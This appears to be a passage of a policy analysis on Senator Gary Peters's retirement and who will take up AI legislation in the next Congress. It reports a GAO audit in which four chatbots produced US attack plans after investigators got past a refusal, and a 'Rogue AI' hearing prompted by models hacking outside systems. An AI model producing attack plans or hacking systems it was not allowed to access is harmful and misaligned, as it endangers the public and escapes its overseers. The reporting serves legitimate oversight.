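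Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, gave the bluntest warning, raising the possibility of AI "destroying humanity" and doubting that Congress could control it. In the transcript published with *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023), Peters moved on to whether unrestricted innovation would benefit everyone. He later asked each witness for the one thing the government should do. They suggested amending the Civil Rights Act, changing companies' incentives through penalties and liability, and creating a federal agency to fund AI that helps workers. None of them proposed testing frontier models before release.

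### Would rules for frontier models have lasted?

The main federal body that evaluates frontier models has a weaker legal basis than Peters's training course. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. A year later, Congress had still not authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An administration could therefore probably close it without a vote in Congress, whereas the AI Training Act requires OMB to provide the course until 2032.

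That supports Peters's preference for statute, but not his focus on government use. The center and the Chief AI Officers both survived the change of president without a statute. Training purchasing staff also cannot replace testing models.

The House draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which FedScoop described, would establish the center in law and authorize $100 million a year for three years. It would also require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which none of Peters's laws does. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop frontier models. It is uncertain how well such rules would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because the effectiveness of the available legal and policy measures was still unclear.

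Some people make the opposite complaint, that federal rules on buying AI are already too demanding. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that AI guidance adds to the ordinary purchasing regulations, and that agencies and vendors can struggle to tell when in a purchase they should assess risk. Langevin was discussing the guidance as a whole, not Peters's bills, but the PREPARED for AI Act would have added more assessments and contract terms. Heavy requirements can also favor big companies. At the November hearing, Acemoglu said that Europe's data protection law may have done so, because large firms could better afford to comply.

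Langevin found that Trump's more flexible memo makes consistent implementation harder, because each agency has to design more of its own procedures and small agencies often lack the staff to do so. The complaint about burden applies much more strongly to the PREPARED for AI Act than to the two AI laws Peters led, which put nearly all of their duties on OMB and the agencies rather than on vendors.

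## What does his retirement change in the Senate?

Peters leaves the Senate on 3 January 2027, the day his party regains control of it. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire succeeds him as the leading Democrat on HSGAC and plans an early hearing on the dangers of commercial AI. There is no public sign yet that she will take up his unfinished bills on how agencies use AI. Most of the Republicans who co-sponsored those bills have left the Senate or are about to. His absence could first matter in December 2027, when parts of the Advancing American AI Act start to expire.

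### The timing

Republicans won the Senate, so Peters lost the HSGAC chair to Rand Paul in January 2025. He announced the same month that he would not run again. Democrats then won a 56–44 majority in November 2026 (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). They take over both chambers, and gain subpoena power, when the new Congress meets on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A party's senior member on a committee normally becomes its chair when the party gains control, so Peters would have been in line to lead HSGAC again if he had run and won.

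Peters's seat stays with the Democrats because Abdul El-Sayed beat the Republican Mike Rogers (Nissen, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed triumphs in bitter US Senate contest over Mike Rogers*). But El-Sayed doesn't inherit Peters's seniority, so he will start near the bottom in seniority on whichever committees he joins.

If Peters had chaired the committee a second time, he could probably have moved his four stalled bills out of it again, because a chair largely decides which bills a committee votes on. Getting them through the full Senate would have been much harder, as he found when Democrats last controlled it.

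### His AI work after the announcement

Peters seems to have done little new legislative work on AI since January 2025. The clearest exception is a workforce bill that he appears to have reintroduced that year with Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. His office's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Boost America's AI Workforce Pipeline* describes an earlier version, the AI and Critical Technology Workforce Framework Act, from the 2023–24 Congress.

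That version would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to define the main kinds of AI jobs and the knowledge and skills each needs. Schools, training programs and employers could then have used the same definitions. NIST already publishes such a framework for cybersecurity, and the bill would have updated it. The bill had a much wider audience than the AI Training Act, but it would not have changed how agencies use AI.

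The index to the Congressional Record on GovInfo lists 11 bills and two resolutions that Peters introduced between January and late May 2026, none of them on AI. They cover subjects such as fruit-fly research, drones near NASA sites, the Great Lakes and whistleblower protection. The index also lists no AI bills that he co-sponsored and no floor remarks by him on AI. Its entries are only a few words long, so a broader bill, such as the one on a cyber workforce strategy for the Defense Department, could contain an AI provision that the index doesn't mention. News coverage from June to December shows no AI bill by him either, but minor bills often get no coverage.

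Losing the committee chair seems at least as good an explanation for this as retirement. Peters lost it in the same month that he announced he was leaving. As the senior Democrat in the minority, he could no longer schedule votes, and the new chairman had voted against the PREPARED for AI Act. Peters still introduced 13 measures in five months, so he was not reducing his legislative work ahead of retirement. He may also have thought that the bills he had ready were out of date.

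### What Hassan plans to do

Hassan, who co-sponsored the Romney bill, has been more interested in frontier risk than Peters was. She asked GAO to investigate how people could use commercially available AI for malicious purposes.

GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, according to the Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (WGAU, 2026). All four produced plans for attacks in the United States, each in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans aimed at mass casualties and two at the electrical grid. In one test the chatbot first refused to give the most dangerous details, but the investigators got around its safeguards. GAO published the results on 18 November 2026.

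GAO checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting sites, and found some errors, such as roads in the wrong place. It concluded that misuse of the technology was "a growing risk to national and economic security". The companies largely replied that they were still improving their products.

The audit is good evidence that the safeguards on four leading products could fail when trained investigators tried to bypass them, but weaker evidence about how likely an attack is. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a written plan, and it is hard to know how much a chatbot adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere. The companies have also had several months since the tests to change their models.

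Hassan drew a stronger conclusion, saying that if Congress did not act, it was "a question of when — not if" someone would use AI to carry out a major attack. She promised that one of her first hearings in January would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. That is a big change from Peters's agenda. GAO's best-known AI work in the committee's subject area has examined whether agencies follow the rules for their own systems, whereas this audit tested products that anyone can use.

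### How far the committee can reach

HSGAC had already turned toward frontier risk under a Republican before Hassan took over. On 30 September 2026, its subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held a hearing titled "Rogue AI". Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists among the witnesses the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, called the hearing after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems, including government websites. Peters's retirement therefore did not cause the shift, but it removes a senior Democrat who might have turned the committee's attention back to federal agencies.

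Hawley used the hearing to promote a planned bill on liability. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing consumer protection and injury law could support some civil cases. He was less confident about criminal law, because prosecutors must often prove intent, a standard written for humans. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless.

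Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wanted Congress to require evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally, before any release. He also wanted companies to preserve the models' written reasoning so that investigators could trace what an agent did and why.

Democrats on the subcommittee mostly called for mandatory standards. A day after AI executives signed voluntary commitments at the White House, Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said such commitments were not enough. Republicans were split. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody asked about transparency and incident reporting.

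But holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law. HSGAC can examine almost anything that bears on homeland security, and in January Hassan will be able to seek subpoenas, which are harder to turn down than invitations. Hawley said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined his invitation to the September hearing; OpenAI said it received the invitation only the Friday before.

Bills that set binding rules for AI companies would mostly go to other committees, because Senate rules send most bills to the committee responsible for their main subject. Rules on commercial products usually go to the Commerce Committee, and changes to liability or criminal law usually go to Judiciary. HSGAC has a stronger claim to bills that give duties to the Department of Homeland Security, such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it took up in 2022.

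Hassan could probably do the same for AI-assisted attacks, for example by requiring the department to test models or collect incident reports. She could also revive Peters's idea of putting safety terms into federal contracts. A general requirement to test models before release would probably have to come from another committee, or from a deal among several.

### Who will handle AI in 2027?

Democrats spent much of November arguing about whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee on 29 September, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal on 19 November in a letter to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen.

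The letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), asked them to "consider" a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology. It would complement existing committees rather than replace them. Hickenlooper did not say whether the committee could write bills. This matters because some select and special committees, such as the intelligence committee, can send bills to the full Senate, while others, such as the aging committee, can only investigate and recommend.

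Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of senators and representatives. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that the committee would help develop bipartisan legislation, while existing committees would get a stronger role in overseeing the industry. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until it closed in 1995. A joint committee could avoid some duplication between the chambers, but the House would have to agree to create it.

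Schumer favored working through the existing committees. His spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with their incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda for January. On 1 December he beat Van Hollen 38–12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The existing committees are therefore most likely to handle AI legislation, at least at first. A select committee is still possible, since Schumer has given Luján a place on his leadership team.

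The Commerce Committee has already asserted a role in AI governance. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, published a framework with six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the framework includes a role for the federal government in testing.

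Schumer's last attempt to coordinate AI policy gives some reason for caution. In 2023 he ran much of the Senate's AI work through closed meetings. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) called this a "consequential mistake". Peters held his hearings that year in public. They did not get his bills passed, but they left a record of what witnesses advised and which senators objected.

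None of these plans includes much on how agencies use AI. Hickenlooper's letter does not mention it. Van Hollen has urged the Federal Aviation Administration to pause a new AI tool for air traffic control until the agency has tested it more, but he was responding to one system, not proposing general rules. Under Schumer's approach, the subject would stay with HSGAC, where it would compete with Hassan's interest in terrorism and cyberattacks.

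### Who will carry on his unfinished bills?

The best prospect is in the House, where Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act on 27 April 2026. The bill combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals and draws on the recommendations of the House AI task force, which the two men led in the previous Congress, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

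One part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), "AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment", takes its name from Peters's AI LEAD Act. It has sections on a Chief AI Officers Council, AI officers in agencies and reports by GAO. If the bill passed, these officers' positions would no longer depend on an OMB memo. But this part also has a sunset clause, so Congress would eventually have to renew it, as with Peters's 2022 act.

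No part of the bill has a title that refers to the TAG Act's notices and appeals or the PREPARED for AI Act's contract terms. The sponsors say the bill would promote consistent use of risk-management frameworks, which may address some of the same issues. The bill would do little about frontier risk. It would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law for six years and authorize $10 million for it in 2027, but would give it no power to regulate companies or make them share data.

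The House sent the bill to seven committees on the day Lieu introduced it. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, showed no further action as of early September. Unless Congress passes the bill in the next few weeks, it will expire on 3 January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House may suit Lieu better, but a senator would still need to take up the part on AI officers.

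Of the four Republicans who co-sponsored Peters's stalled bills, only James Lankford is still in the Senate, and he opposed the PREPARED for AI Act. Mike Braun left in January 2025 to become governor of Indiana, Thom Tillis did not run again in 2026, and Democrats won John Cornyn's seat in Texas. The loss of these Republicans may matter more than the loss of Peters himself, since the 56 Democrats still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster.

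### Will anyone renew the inventory duty?

Renewing the legal duty to publish inventories should be much easier than passing any of the four bills. Congress could replace "5 years" with a longer period. Trump created the inventories in his first term, so he has no obvious reason to veto an extension. The annual defense bill, which included the original act in 2022, would be a natural place for it. Congress usually finishes that bill in December, so the 2027 bill would pass just before the act's provisions start to lapse.

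The renewal lacks an obvious sponsor. None of the section titles in the American Leadership in AI Act mentions inventories, and it is unclear whether anyone else in Congress is preparing an extension. Hassan is the natural candidate because her committee handled the original act. She could also use the renewal to fix some of the inventories' problems, for instance by requiring permanent identifiers for AI systems and complete answers about safeguards. These changes would make the inventories more useful, but they would also give opponents more to object to than a change of date would.
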